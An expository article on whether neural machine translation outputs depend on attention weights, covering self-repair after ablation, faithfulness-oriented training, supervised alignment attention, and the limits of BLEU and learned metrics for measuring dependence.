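When removing a head does little harm, the head may have been unimportant, or other parts of the model may have compensated for its loss. Interpretability researchers call this compensation self-repair. It requires no further training, because every later layer computes its output from the altered running vector. For example, a later head may add more of some content when an earlier head no longer supplies it.

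Some repair can happen without any other head, because transformers rescale the running vector before they use it, so removing one contribution makes the others relatively larger. Suppose the running vector is (6, 8), which has length 10, and a larger second number makes "red" more likely. Rescaling the vector to length 1 turns the second number into 0.80. Ablating a head that contributed (0, 2) leaves (6, 6), whose second number is 0.71 after rescaling. It would have been 0.60 if the vector were still divided by the old length, so rescaling alone makes up for about half of the loss.

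Self-repair makes a head look less important than it normally is. Zero-ablation can make it look more important, because it may give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. The two errors may partly cancel, but BLEU alone isn't enough to tell by how much.

One way to measure self-repair is to ablate a head twice, once with all later heads held at their normal outputs and once with them free to respond. If the ablation does less damage when the later heads are free to respond, they have compensated. Zhang and colleagues come close to this comparison, since their path patching holds other activations fixed and their ablations do not. But they report the effect of path patching as a change in the correct word's score and the effect of ablation as a change in accuracy, so the difference between the two doesn't measure repair.

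The large losses at least show that self-repair has limits. When Lasnier and colleagues removed 1% of the heads, translation from English collapsed, so the other 99% could not replace them. Removing a whole group tests this better than removing single heads, because it also removes the most likely substitutes. The small losses from removing random heads are harder to interpret, because those heads may have done nothing useful or other heads may have compensated for their removal.

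The Gemma model kept writing English without its language heads. This may be repair, in which other heads compensate for the missing ones, or the model may write English by default and not need those heads to do so. Translation between two other languages, such as from German into French, could help separate these explanations. If the model switched to English after losing its language heads, the default would be the better explanation. If it kept writing French, other heads would probably have compensated.

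## Can a translation model be trained to depend more on its attention?

Training can make a recurrent translation model's output change much more often in response to changes in its attention weights, without lowering its BLEU score. It is less certain that the weights then explain the output better, because the training rewards the same output changes that the tests count. Researchers have also trained attention to match word alignments, but better alignments don't show that the output depends on the weights.

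### A score for dependence

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned three tests from their 2019 study (largest weight removed, equal weights and shuffled weights) into a score. The faithfulness score is the share of output words that change in all three:

$$F = \frac{\text{output words that change in every test}}{\text{all output words}}$$

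Suppose a model translates "ein rotes Hemd" as "a red shirt". If "red" and "shirt" change in every test, while "a" stays the same when the weights are made equal, the score is 2/3. The shuffling test is fairly lenient, because the researchers shuffle the weights several times and count a word as changed if any shuffle changes it.

They scored recurrent models that translate Czech and German talks into English. With ordinary training, the German-English model scored 76% for content words and 32% for function words. These figures are close to the 79% and 32% that follow from the preservation rates in the 2019 study.

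### Penalizing words that survive

The score itself can't guide training. A word either changes or doesn't, so a tiny adjustment to the network usually leaves the score where it was and provides no gradient to follow. Moradi and colleagues therefore used the probability of the original word, which varies smoothly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \log p(\hat{y} \mid x, c')$$

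Here $\hat{y}$ is the word the model produces with its own attention weights, and $c'$ is the context vector computed from disturbed weights. Minimizing the sum trains the model to translate well with normal attention and to give $\hat{y}$ a low probability when attention is disturbed. The full version has one such term for each of the three tests.

If the probability of "red" under disturbed attention falls from 0.60 to 0.10, its logarithm falls from −0.51 to −2.30. The logarithm has no lower limit, so this term could overwhelm the translation objective. To prevent this, the researchers stopped rewarding reductions below −2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.08. They also trained each model normally before adding the term, because models trained with it from the start learned poorly.

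In the equations of *Training with Adversaries to Improve Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, 2020), the disturbance changes only the context vector, not the decoder's state. To make $\hat{y}$ less probable, the network therefore has to respond more strongly to the context vector and rely less on its state alone.

The table gives the faithfulness scores. The middle rows show models trained against only one kind of disturbance, and the last row shows a different method, which penalizes spread-out attention.

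| Training | Czech-English, content words | Czech-English, function words | German-English, content words | German-English, function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 33% | 76% | 32% |
| Against removal of the largest weight | 86% | 74% | 87% | 82% |
| Against equal weights | 83% | 54% | 80% | 58% |
| Against shuffled weights | 83% | 71% | 82% | 72% |
| Against all three | 89% | 82% | 89% | 86% |
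| Penalty for spread-out attention | 73% | 33% | 76% | 33% |

Training against all three disturbances raised the scores for content words by 11 and 13 points and for function words by 49 and 54. It mostly affected words that the decoder could previously guess from the English before them.

BLEU also rose, from 19.68 to 20.4 for Czech-English and from 24.85 to 25.21 for German-English. These are averages over three models of each kind, and the ordinary models received extra training steps to keep the comparison fair. The scores in the table come from different versions, which the researchers picked for high faithfulness among those within 0.5 BLEU of the best validation result. The version that scored 89% may therefore not have improved in BLEU.

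Moradi and colleagues suggest that the extra term improves translation by stopping the decoder from relying too much on familiar English phrases. In one of their examples, the ordinary model translates "es ist alles hier" (it's all here) as "it's all right", and disturbing its attention doesn't change that output. The retrained model translates the sentence correctly. This mechanism is plausible, but a few chosen examples can't show how much of the gain it explains.

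### Which words changed most

The researchers also broke the score down by part of speech:

| | German-English, ordinary | German-English, retrained | Czech-English, ordinary | Czech-English, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 13% | 63% | 17% | 50% |
| Punctuation | 19% | 70% | 28% | 66% |
| Determiners | 35% | 74% | 38% | 70% |
| Pronouns | 42% | 78% | 35% | 75% |
| Verbs | 47% | 80% | 50% | 81% |
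| Nouns | 63% | 87% | 64% | 85% |
| Adjectives | 68% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Numbers | 84% | 86% | 79% | 86% |

The results for numbers hardly changed in the German-English model, presumably because it could seldom predict a number from the preceding English words and so already had to take it from the source.

These figures don't fit the earlier ones. Nouns, verbs and adjectives all score below 70% in the ordinary German-English model, yet content words as a whole score 76%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The order of the categories is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

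### Sharp attention without more dependence

One might expect a model to depend more on its attention if it puts nearly all the weight on one source word. Moradi and colleagues tested this with a penalty on entropy, a measure of how spread out the weights are. They divide it by its largest possible value for the sentence:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

$H$ is 0 when one of the $N$ source words has all the weight and 1 when the weights are equal. The weights 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245 from the shirt example give an $H$ of 0.76, while 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02 give 0.18.

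The penalty made attention much sharper, reducing the average from 0.23 to 0.11 for Czech-English and from 0.29 to 0.14 for German-English. The faithfulness scores stayed the same or, for Czech-English content words, fell by five points. The models trained against disturbed attention had slightly less sharp weights than the ordinary ones, with averages of 0.27 and 0.32.

The two results are consistent. Sharpening changes the mixture of source vectors that reaches the decoder, but the decoder can still produce "of" from the preceding English without using that mixture. An attention grid with one dark cell in each row is therefore not evidence that the output depends on those cells, even though it looks like a confident explanation.

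### Dependence or fragility?

The most serious weakness of the retraining result is that the model was trained on the same disturbances later used to test it, although the test sentences were new. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how misleading this can be. They gave a movie-review classifier a detector that recognized texts with missing words and altered the classifier's confidence on them. A common faithfulness score for attention, based on how much confidence falls when the highest-weighted words are removed, rose from 0.18 to 0.89, even though the classifier's explanations and its accuracy on ordinary reviews did not change.

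A translation decoder could similarly learn to detect unfamiliar context vectors and switch to another word, without using normal context vectors any more than before. The extra training term rewards this shortcut as much as it rewards real dependence.

The models trained against one disturbance provide a partial check, because they were not trained against the other two. When a model was trained against removal of the largest weight, the share of Czech-English function words that changed when the weights were made equal rose from 48% to 87%. Moradi and colleagues take such results as a sign that the decoder now depends more on attention in general.

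But transfer was weak in the other direction. The German-English model trained against equal weights changed all its function words in that test, up from 48%. When the researchers removed its largest weight instead, only 60% of function words changed, and content words stayed at 81%. Much of what this model learned seems to have been a reaction to evenly blended vectors. All three disturbances also take weight away from the same source word, so training a model against one and testing it on another is a limited test of transfer.

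The score also doesn't reflect which word replaces the original. Suppose an experimenter moves the weight from "rotes" to "Hemd" when the model is about to write "red". If the decoder uses its attention to choose what to translate, "shirt" should become more likely. If the decoder is merely sensitive to any disturbance, any word might appear. Both outcomes count equally towards the score, so recording the replacement words would make the test more informative.

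A higher score isn't clearly better for function words, because the preceding English often determines them. Moradi and colleagues note that the extra term can exclude function words, but argue that source information can help with these words too, especially when they depend on something far away.

They also distinguish faithfulness from robustness, a model's ability to withstand small disturbances such as typing errors, and say they did not study whether their training affects robustness. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020) has nearly the opposite aim. It trains recurrent classifiers to tolerate disturbed attention and presents the result as more interpretable. The two aims are compatible if a model ignores slight changes to its weights but reacts when the most important source word loses its weight. A model that changes its output after *any* disturbance would score well on faithfulness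 but translate slightly unusual sentences poorly.

Another approach is to reduce the overlap between the encoder's vectors, which makes it harder for one source position to substitute for another. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports that Mohankumar and colleagues trained recurrent networks to keep these vectors more distinct. Erasing the inputs with high attention weights then changed the networks' decisions more easily. The training objective doesn't directly reward a network for changing its output when its attention is disturbed, so this approach is less open to the objection that the model was trained to pass the test.

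### Training attention towards known alignments

Before the dispute over explanation began, researchers were already training attention to match word alignments, mainly to improve translation. In *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) used the alignment program GIZA++ to link the words in their training sentences. They then penalized the model during training for attention weights that differed from those links. At test time, the model computed its weights as usual, without any links.

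In a recurrent Chinese-English model trained on 1.8 million sentence pairs, the alignment error rate fell from 50.6 to 43.3, and BLEU rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points on three test sets. With only 30,000 training pairs, BLEU rose from 35.9 to 40.7. The network evidently learned something from the alignments it had trouble learning from sentence pairs alone, particularly when it had few of them.

Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, also improved both alignment and BLEU in this way, and called sharp attention "a great property". One of their variants shows that alignment can improve while BLEU gets worse. They first trained the network on alignment alone, then froze everything up to the decoder's state and trained only the output layers to translate. Agreement with human alignments was slightly better than in the original model (F1 of 47.4 against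 45.8), but BLEU on one test set fell from 35.59 to 28.59. BLEU probably fell because the frozen encoder and decoder had never learned to translate, and sensible attention weights could not make up for that.

In a Transformer, alignment can improve greatly without affecting BLEU. In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) trained one of the 16 cross-attention heads in the second-to-last decoder layer to follow word alignments. They took these alignments either from the averaged attention of an ordinary Transformer or from GIZA++. The table shows the results for German-English.

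| Source of the attention weights | Alignment error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, averaged over the layer's heads | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| One head trained on alignments from the ordinary model | 31.1 | 33.1 |
| Same, with the whole translation visible | 21.2 | 33.2 |
| Same, but trained on GIZA++ alignments | 17.5 | 33.1 |

The two lowest error rates come from attention weights computed in a separate run of the decoder, which takes the complete translation as input, so those weights played no part in producing the translation. Even the weights that gave the error rate of 31.1 may have had little influence on it, because Garg and colleagues trained only one head so that the model could rely on the others.

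Aligned attention, like sharp attention, doesn't prove that a model depends on its weights. The added training objective rewards the model for putting weight on "rotes" when it should write "red", but doesn't require the decoder to use the information this brings in. In the recurrent models, the better weights probably contributed to the BLEU gains, since all new source information passes through a single set of weights. But the alignments may also have helped the encoder learn better vectors. None of these three studies changed the weights after training to see whether the output changed too.

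### Attempts with Transformers

Moradi and colleagues chose models with one attention head because the output of a Transformer may depend more on some heads than on others, which makes a single score hard to define. They expect larger models to score worse, since a stronger decoder is better at guessing the next word. That isn't certain, because Voita and colleagues found that Transformers trained on more data generally relied more on the source, although training on more data is different from using a larger network.

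Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence that guided attention can change what a Transformer relies on, in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*. They studied how models choose between French pronouns such as "il" and "elle" when translating the English "it". The correct choice often depends on a noun in an earlier sentence. Professional translators marked the words that helped them decide, and the researchers trained the model to attend to those words. They then hid words from the model and measured how often it preferred the correct pronoun to the wrong one.

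| Words hidden | Ordinary model | Guided attention from the start | Guided attention after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Words that translators marked | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| Random words | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |

Hiding the marked words lowered the ordinary model's score by 7.4 points, only slightly more than hiding random words did. It lowered the score of the model given guidance after ordinary training by 31.7 points, to close to the 50% expected from guessing. Unlike the disturbances in the study by Moradi and colleagues, hiding words was not part of the training objective, so this model was not trained on the test itself.

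Like the earlier deletion tests, though, this shows that the model depends on the words, but not whether it depends on their attention weights. In addition, the guidance in the model with the largest drop applied to self-attention rather than cross-attention. Overall translation quality, measured by BLEU with correct French context, rose from 33.5 to 33.9 when guidance began at the start of training but fell to 32.3 when it began later.

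Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Calibration for Transformer in Neural Machine Translation*, let disturbances determine where the attention should go. They trained a small additional network to damage the translation while changing the cross-attention weights as little as possible. For each source word, it chooses a number $m$ between 0 and 1 and replaces the weight $\alpha$ with

$$\alpha' = m\,\alpha + (1-m)\,\frac{1}{n},$$

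where $n$ is the number of source words. A low $m$ means that the translation suffers when this word's weight moves towards the average. The translator then multiplies the original weight by $e^{1-m}$, which raises it by a factor of up to 2.7, and combines the result with its ordinary attention.

English-German BLEU rose from 27.37 to 28.1 with the best of three ways of combining the original and new weights, and English-Romanian BLEU, with far less training data, rose from 22.56 to 24.00. In the English-German model, the weights became more even in the lower three decoder layers and sharper in the upper three, so here too attention improved without simply becoming sharper. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often disturbing the new weights changes the output. Their method puts more weight on words whose weights already mattered, which could make the weights a better guide to the source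 without making the decoder depend on them more.

*Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) applies a related idea to text classifiers, hiding words that have high attention weights and using the effect to adjust the attention. Accuracy on news topics rose from 83.1% to 84.8%, but only to 83.3% when the attention parameters stayed fixed. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the attention rather than from training on incomplete texts. However, higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the classifier's decisions depend more on its attention weights.

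## What can BLEU and similar scores show about dependence?

A steady BLEU score is weak evidence that a translation doesn't depend on its attention weights, because BLEU never compares the translation with the one the model would otherwise have written. Many experiments on attention still rely on this inference. Researchers change the attention, BLEU barely moves, and they conclude that the model did not need what they changed. The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

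1. Two sets of translations with the same score are nearly the same.
2. The score falls when the meaning gets worse.
3. The average over a test set reflects the words that most need the source.
4. The score had room to fall, and the experiment was precise enough to detect a fall.

### Equal scores for different translations

Suppose the reference is "a man in a red shirt is riding a bike". The intact model ends its translation with "bicycle", and after a change to its attention it ends with "horse". In both outputs, only the last word differs from the reference, so both have n-gram precisions of 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7. The product is 0.6 and its fourth root is 0.880, so both translations score 88.0 BLEU, even though the change made a correct translation wrong.

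The position of an error affects BLEU more than its meaning does. Replacing "red" with "blue" in the same sentence gives 65.8, so a wrong colour lowers the score about three times as much as a wrong vehicle. This is only because the colour is in the middle of the sentence, where it belongs to more runs of two, three and four words than the vehicle does at the end.

Gains and losses can also cancel out over a whole test set. If a change alters 200 of 1,000 translations, moving half of them closer to the references and half further away, BLEU may not change, even though a fifth of the translations depended on what was altered. When Michel and colleagues removed single heads from their English-French model, eight removals changed BLEU significantly, and four of those raised it. A rise is as much evidence of dependence as a fall, and a head that helped some translations as much as it harmed others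 would appear to have no effect.

Many word changes don't affect the score because neither the original word nor its replacement matches the reference. In the caption experiment that Habacker and colleagues reproduced, the ordinary model's output matched the reference at only about 37% of word positions. At the other 63%, it could have written a different word without losing accuracy.

Using the intact model's output as the reference partly solves this problem. An unchanged translation then scores 100, and one that replaces "bicycle" with "horse" scores 88.0. The score now measures change instead of quality, but it still depends too much on a word's position.

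### What an average hides

A small calculation shows how few words it takes to move BLEU, and how many important ones can change without moving it much. Let $q$ be the share of output words that survive a change. If each word survives independently of its neighbours, a share $q^n$ of the runs of $n$ words survives. If we also assume that the new words never match the reference and that the length stays the same, BLEU changes by a factor of

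$$(q \cdot q^2 \cdot q^3 \cdot q^4)^{1/4} = q^{2.5}.$$

Suppose numbers make up 1% of the words in a set of translations, and a change to the attention weights makes every number wrong. Then $q$ is 0.99 and BLEU falls from 30.0 to 29.3. Many researchers would call this loss negligible, even though every number depended on the weights.

WMT (2025), the annual translation competition, warns that serious errors can get "hidden in the average" when the surrounding translations are nearly perfect. It therefore invites researchers to submit test suites, which are sets of sentences built around one problem. In tests by You and colleagues, for example, fixing self-attention lowered the larger English-German model's score by only 0.5 BLEU, but the share of cases in which the model failed to detect a missing "nicht" rose from 6.0% to 8.6%.

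### Why BLEU can collapse when 40% of the words survive

BLEU can also exaggerate dependence. Moradi and colleagues found that 53% of function words and 11% of content words stayed the same under uniform weights. Function words made up 68% of the output, so the overall share is

$$0.68 \times 0.53 + 0.32 \times 0.11 = 0.396,$$

or about 40%. Yet uniform weights lowered a caption model from 31.3 BLEU to 1.9 in the experiment by Vashishth and colleagues.

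These results agree much more closely than they seem to. If each word survives independently with probability 0.396, only $0.396^4$, or about 2.5%, of four-word sequences survive. By the formula above, BLEU should then fall to about a tenth of its original value. That predicts a drop from 31.3 to 3.1 on the captions (the observed score was 1.9) and from 12.6 to 1.2 on News Commentary (the observed score was 0.8). The survival rate comes from a different model and the opposite translation direction, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that BLEU can fall close to zero even when about 40% of the words survive.

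Both predictions are slightly too high. We would expect this because errors could compound when Vashishth and colleagues changed every step, but not when Moradi and colleagues changed one step at a time. Moradi and colleagues also counted the end-of-sentence symbol, which usually stays the same but is not counted in BLEU.

Survival isn't really independent, because function words often appear next to each other and survive together. At the same rates, a run of four function words would survive 7.9% of the time and a run of four content words 0.015% of the time. The surviving runs are therefore mostly function words.

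### A score needs a floor

Whether a loss in BLEU is large depends on how far the score could have fallen. The right floor depends on the question, and for questions about attention it is the score of a model trained without attention, which was 14.9 BLEU on the captions. Measured from that floor, the caption model that kept 84% of its BLEU score kept only 60% of attention's benefit.

For questions about the source, the floor should be the score of a model that has no useful source sentence. The easiest way to get one is to give the intact model the wrong source sentences and score its output against the original references. Captions resemble one another, so phrases such as "a man in a" would match fairly often by chance. Pruthi and colleagues, who ran the original caption experiment, did not report such a floor. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 14.9 comes from the single encoder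 vector and how much comes from wording that captions share.

### Several training runs and a significance test

Two sources of chance affect these scores, and they need different checks. One is the choice of test sentences, which researchers usually check with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recompute the scores of both versions of the model, and do this perhaps a thousand times. If one version scores higher in nearly every draw, the choice of sentences probably doesn't explain the gap.

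Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, estimated that across 14 language pairs, a difference of 0.87 BLEU gave an 80% chance that the gap was statistically significant. A difference of 3.0 gave an 80% chance that human ratings would also show a significant difference in the same direction. Many of the gaps in research on attention are smaller than both. On the captions, weak pressure to avoid the aligned words lowered BLEU by 0.7 points and strong pressure lowered it by 3.8.

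Lavie and colleagues stress that these thresholds can't replace a significance test on the data at hand. The thresholds come from systems that different teams built. Two versions of one model produce many identical sentences, so a smaller gap between their scores can be significant. For example, Michel and colleagues found significant losses from removing single attention heads, although none exceeded 0.53 points.

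Scores also vary by chance from one training run to another. The bootstrap doesn't measure this variation, because it compares two finished models. Researchers can change the attention in a finished model and measure the effect on that model without retraining it. They need more runs only to learn whether other models behave the same way. But if they retrain the model with different attention, they need several runs for any comparison.

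The caption experiment used five runs of each kind, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 2.3 BLEU. Weak pressure lowered the average by 0.73 points. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is 0.68, and a 95% interval runs from a gain of about 0.8 points to a loss of about 2.3. The larger loss would be almost a quarter of what attention adds, so "no significant difference" doesn't establish that there was no difference. Researchers who want to show that a change is harmless should decide beforehand how small a loss counts as none, and then check that the whole interval stays below it.

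With one run of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 1.5 points about a third of the time.

### One dataset, two baselines

Pruthi and colleagues and Vashishth and colleagues both trained recurrent English-German models with attention on the Multi30k captions, and both also trained models with uniform weights. Their scores are far apart:

| | Pruthi and colleagues | Vashishth and colleagues |
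|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 24.4 | 31.3 |
| Uniform weights in training and inference | 18.5 | 20.9 |
| Benefit of learned weights | 5.9 | 10.4 |

The benefit of learning the weights is nearly twice as large in one paper as in the other. Part of the gap in the baselines could come from how the researchers computed BLEU, since Post found differences of up to 1.8 points between common settings. Habacker and colleagues found no BLEU script in the original code and used one program. When the original team told them it had used another, they ran both and got identical scores for all five kinds of model.

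The choice of program is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Both programs might have received text already split into words or lowercased, so this check doesn't rule out a difference in preparation. But if that difference raised all scores in proportion, an increase from 24.4 to 31.3 would come with one from 18.5 to 23.7, not 20.9. The models or their training probably differ as well.

Post's program SacreBLEU reduces this confusion by printing a signature, a line that records the settings. Lasnier and colleagues report using one reference, capitals kept, the FLORES-200 tokenizer, and SacreBLEU version 2.6.0. That tokenizer splits text into pieces of words, so their scores aren't comparable with ordinary BLEU, which uses whole words. Lavie and colleagues list the two as separate metrics. A gap of 4.0 points in the word-piece version, compared with 3.0 in ordinary BLEU, gave an 80% chance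 of a significant difference in human ratings.

### chrF, COMET and MetricX

chrF, a newer metric, compares sequences of characters. With its usual settings, it gives the example sentence about 91 with "bicycle" and about 84 with "horse". The correct translation scores higher because "bicycle" and "bike" both begin with "bi". A similar word with a different spelling, such as "crimson" in place of "red", would get almost no credit.

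COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. COMET-22 computes a score from the source, the translation and the reference. MetricX-25 is based on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Such networks can in principle learn that "bicycle" means the same as "bike" but not "horse".

Every year, WMT tests how well metrics agree with people. The table shows some of its 2025 results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The first two columns show agreement on which of two translation systems is better, and the last shows agreement on which of two translations of the same text is better. The middle column leaves out systems whose developers might have tuned them to raise a metric.

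| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned to a metric | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| A network that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |

BLEU and chrF did better than COMET and MetricX, which surprised the organizers. Tuning partly explains this, because a system tuned to COMET gets a higher COMET score than the quality of its translations warrants. When the organizers excluded such systems, COMET did as well as BLEU. Researchers who study attention seldom tune their models to COMET, so the middle column is more relevant to them. The organizers also suspect that the harder and longer texts and the wider range of languages contributed to the result.

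The 2025 result may not be general. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports that MetricX and COMET agreed best with human judgments, while chrF++, a variant of chrF, agreed less well. BLEU's agreement was close to random for Spanish into Esperanto and moderately good in the other direction. The learned metrics did well even though the ratings they were trained on included no Esperanto.

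According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), WMT changed its test's official measure for single translations in 2026 to a correlation between differences in scores, so the size of a difference now counts as well as its direction. WMT (2026) also made the evaluation of translations in context a primary focus. *Hy-MT3* uses a language model with a written rubric as its main metric, instead of BLEU or COMET. A researcher could ask such a judge directly whether a translation kept the colour of the shirt. But GPT-4.1, the best judge of whole systems in the table, was worse than BLEU at comparing single translations, and researchers need that comparison to see where a change to attention had its effect.

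### Fluent output that ignores the source

Learned metrics can match human judgments fairly often without checking the meaning of a translation, because fluency and accuracy usually go together. This weakness matters more for research on attention than for most uses. The network in the last row of the table receives neither the source nor the reference, so it can measure little beyond how natural the translation sounds. It still reached 0.494 on single translations, against 0.543 for BLEU.

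When cross-attention is damaged, the decoder remains a good model of the target language and may go on producing fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the source, as Ferrando and colleagues observed. Lavie and colleagues describe a test set called CoDrift, with translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Metrics that work without a reference, including versions of COMET and MetricX, often gave these translations high scores. A researcher who relied on such a metric could conclude that a model didn't depend on its attention when it had in fact stopped translating.

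Output in the wrong language causes similar problems. In 2025, some systems translating from English wrote Serbian in the wrong script or produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified the translations that one human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| | English-Bhojpuri | English-Serbian |
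|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 78 | 86 |
| COMET without a reference | 58 | 55 |
| MetricX-25 with a reference | 47 | 51 |
| COMET-22 | 30 | 42 |
| BLEU | 39 | 18 |

Lasnier and colleagues were right to use a separate program to identify the output language when they removed language heads, because neither BLEU nor MetricX would have reliably distinguished a bad French translation from a good English copy.

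Even a perfect quality metric would not measure dependence. Suppose changing the attention weights turns "a man is riding a bike" into the equally good "a man is cycling". The better the metric, the closer the two scores will be, even though the output depended on the weights. Someone who wants to make a translator faster needs to know only whether quality changed, but the change of wording also matters to someone who reads an attention grid as an explanation of the word "bike".

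### Comparing the model with itself

Three measures compare the altered model with the intact one at the same point in the translation. The preservation rate counts how often the most probable next word stays the same. Total variation distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) compare the probabilities of all possible next words. If $P$ is the intact model's distribution and $Q$ the altered one's, then

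$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac12\sum_w |P(w)-Q(w)|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has moved from some words to others, so it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose "red" falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and "blue" rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The distance is 0.15 and the divergence is 0.06. "Red" is still the most probable word, so the preservation rate counts the prediction as unchanged. It would count the prediction as changed if "red" fell from 0.41 to 0.40 and "blue" rose from 0.40 to 0.41.

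KL divergence has no upper limit and is very sensitive to words whose probability falls almost to zero. If "crimson" falls from 0.01 to 0.000001 and "red" gains the difference, the divergence is 0.08, more than in the previous example, but the total variation distance is only 0.01. The two measures can therefore rank the same two changes differently, and a paper that reports only one should include the reason for that choice.

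Vashishth and colleagues applied total variation distance to translation by shuffling the attention weights 100 times at each step and taking the median distance. In text classifiers, the output moved little even when the largest weight had been above 0.75. In translation models it moved much more. These distances support the contrast between the two tasks better than BLEU does because they don't depend on a human reference or on runs of four words.

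Lasnier and colleagues used KL divergence for a different purpose, to choose the position at which to test attention heads. They compared the model's predictions after a clean prompt and after a corrupted one, with the same correct partial translation in both cases, and chose the position where the two distributions differed most. The same calculation would work for comparing predictions made with intact and altered attention.

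Holding the partial translation fixed keeps one early error from spoiling every later comparison. Without it, an extra word at the start would shift the whole sentence, and all the words could count as changed. KL has a further advantage here, because its values add up over a sentence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

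Here $x$ is the source sentence and $y_{<t}$ is the translation before word $t$, sampled from the intact model. An experimenter can therefore estimate the divergence for whole sentences by altering attention at every step and adding up the per-step divergences along translations sampled from the intact model.

A fixed partial translation has a cost, though. It contains words that normal attention helped to choose, and "is riding a" already suggests "bike". The measures will therefore understate how much the model depends on attention for the sentence as a whole. Each measure also misses something else:

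| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU or chrF against a reference | Output and human translation | Changes between words that match equally well or badly |
| COMET or MetricX | Quality of the output | Changes of wording with the same quality, and sometimes fluent errors |
| Preservation rate | Most probable next word | Shifts in probability that leave the top word in place |
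| Total variation distance | All next-word probabilities | Large relative changes in rare words |
| KL | All next-word probabilities | Nothing in principle, but rare words can dominate it |

An experimenter can't tell from the preservation rate, total variation distance or KL divergence whether "bicycle" or "horse" replaced "bike" unless they also record which words gained probability.

Averages can also mislead here. When Moradi and colleagues gave the decoder only the final encoder vector, about 14% of the output stayed the same, but only 2% of content words did. By their counts, roughly two thirds of the unchanged output consisted of end symbols, full stops and question marks.

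### An experiment that would separate the three kinds of dependence

A translation can depend on having an attention mechanism, on the particular weights, or on the source words that get high weight. One experiment could test all three using the same model, sentences and partial translations. For example, each test could use a model that is translating "ein rotes Hemd", has written "a" and is about to write "red".

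| Question | What the experimenter changes | Sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Does "red" need the attention mechanism? | Replace the output of cross-attention with its average over many other sentences, from the first word on | "Red" loses most of its probability |
| Does "red" need these weights? | Use the weights that the model computes one step later, for "shirt" | "Red" becomes less probable |
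| Does "red" need the word "rotes"? | Put "blaues" (blue) in the source and keep the original weights | "Blue" replaces "red" |

Each change is meant to keep the decoder's input close to what it normally receives. An average output is closer to the usual size than a vector of zeros. Borrowed weights produce a mixture of source vectors that the decoder normally receives one step later. The decoder's state is unusual for that mixture, but this is still a fairer test than a uniform blend. With borrowed weights, "shirt" should gain the probability that "red" loses if the decoder uses attention to choose what to translate. If unrelated words gain it instead, the change has probably just disrupted the decoder.

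The experimenter can also keep the largest weight and make the others equal, as Moradi and colleagues did. This tests whether the exact weights matter or only the position of the largest one.

In a Transformer, the experimenter would first change all the cross-attention heads together, because the others could compensate if only one were changed, and then change them one layer at a time. The experimenter should test at least five separately trained models and report results for content words and function words separately, with bootstrap intervals computed by resampling sentences. The experimenter should also produce complete translations under each change, score them with a stated version of BLEU, and have people check them, because a large shift in probabilities may not make a translation worse for the reader. A model trained without attention would provide a lower baseline for those scores.

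The test with "blaues" needs one more step, because the word's content can reach the decoder through several vectors. The experimenter runs the encoder on both sentences, then replaces only the vector for "rotes" with the one for "blaues". If "blue" appears in the translation, the content came through the position that the attention grid highlights. If it appears only after the experimenter swaps the vectors for "ein" and "Hemd", the model used the word "rotes" but got its content from the neighbouring positions, and the attention weight on "rotes" did not explain the translation.
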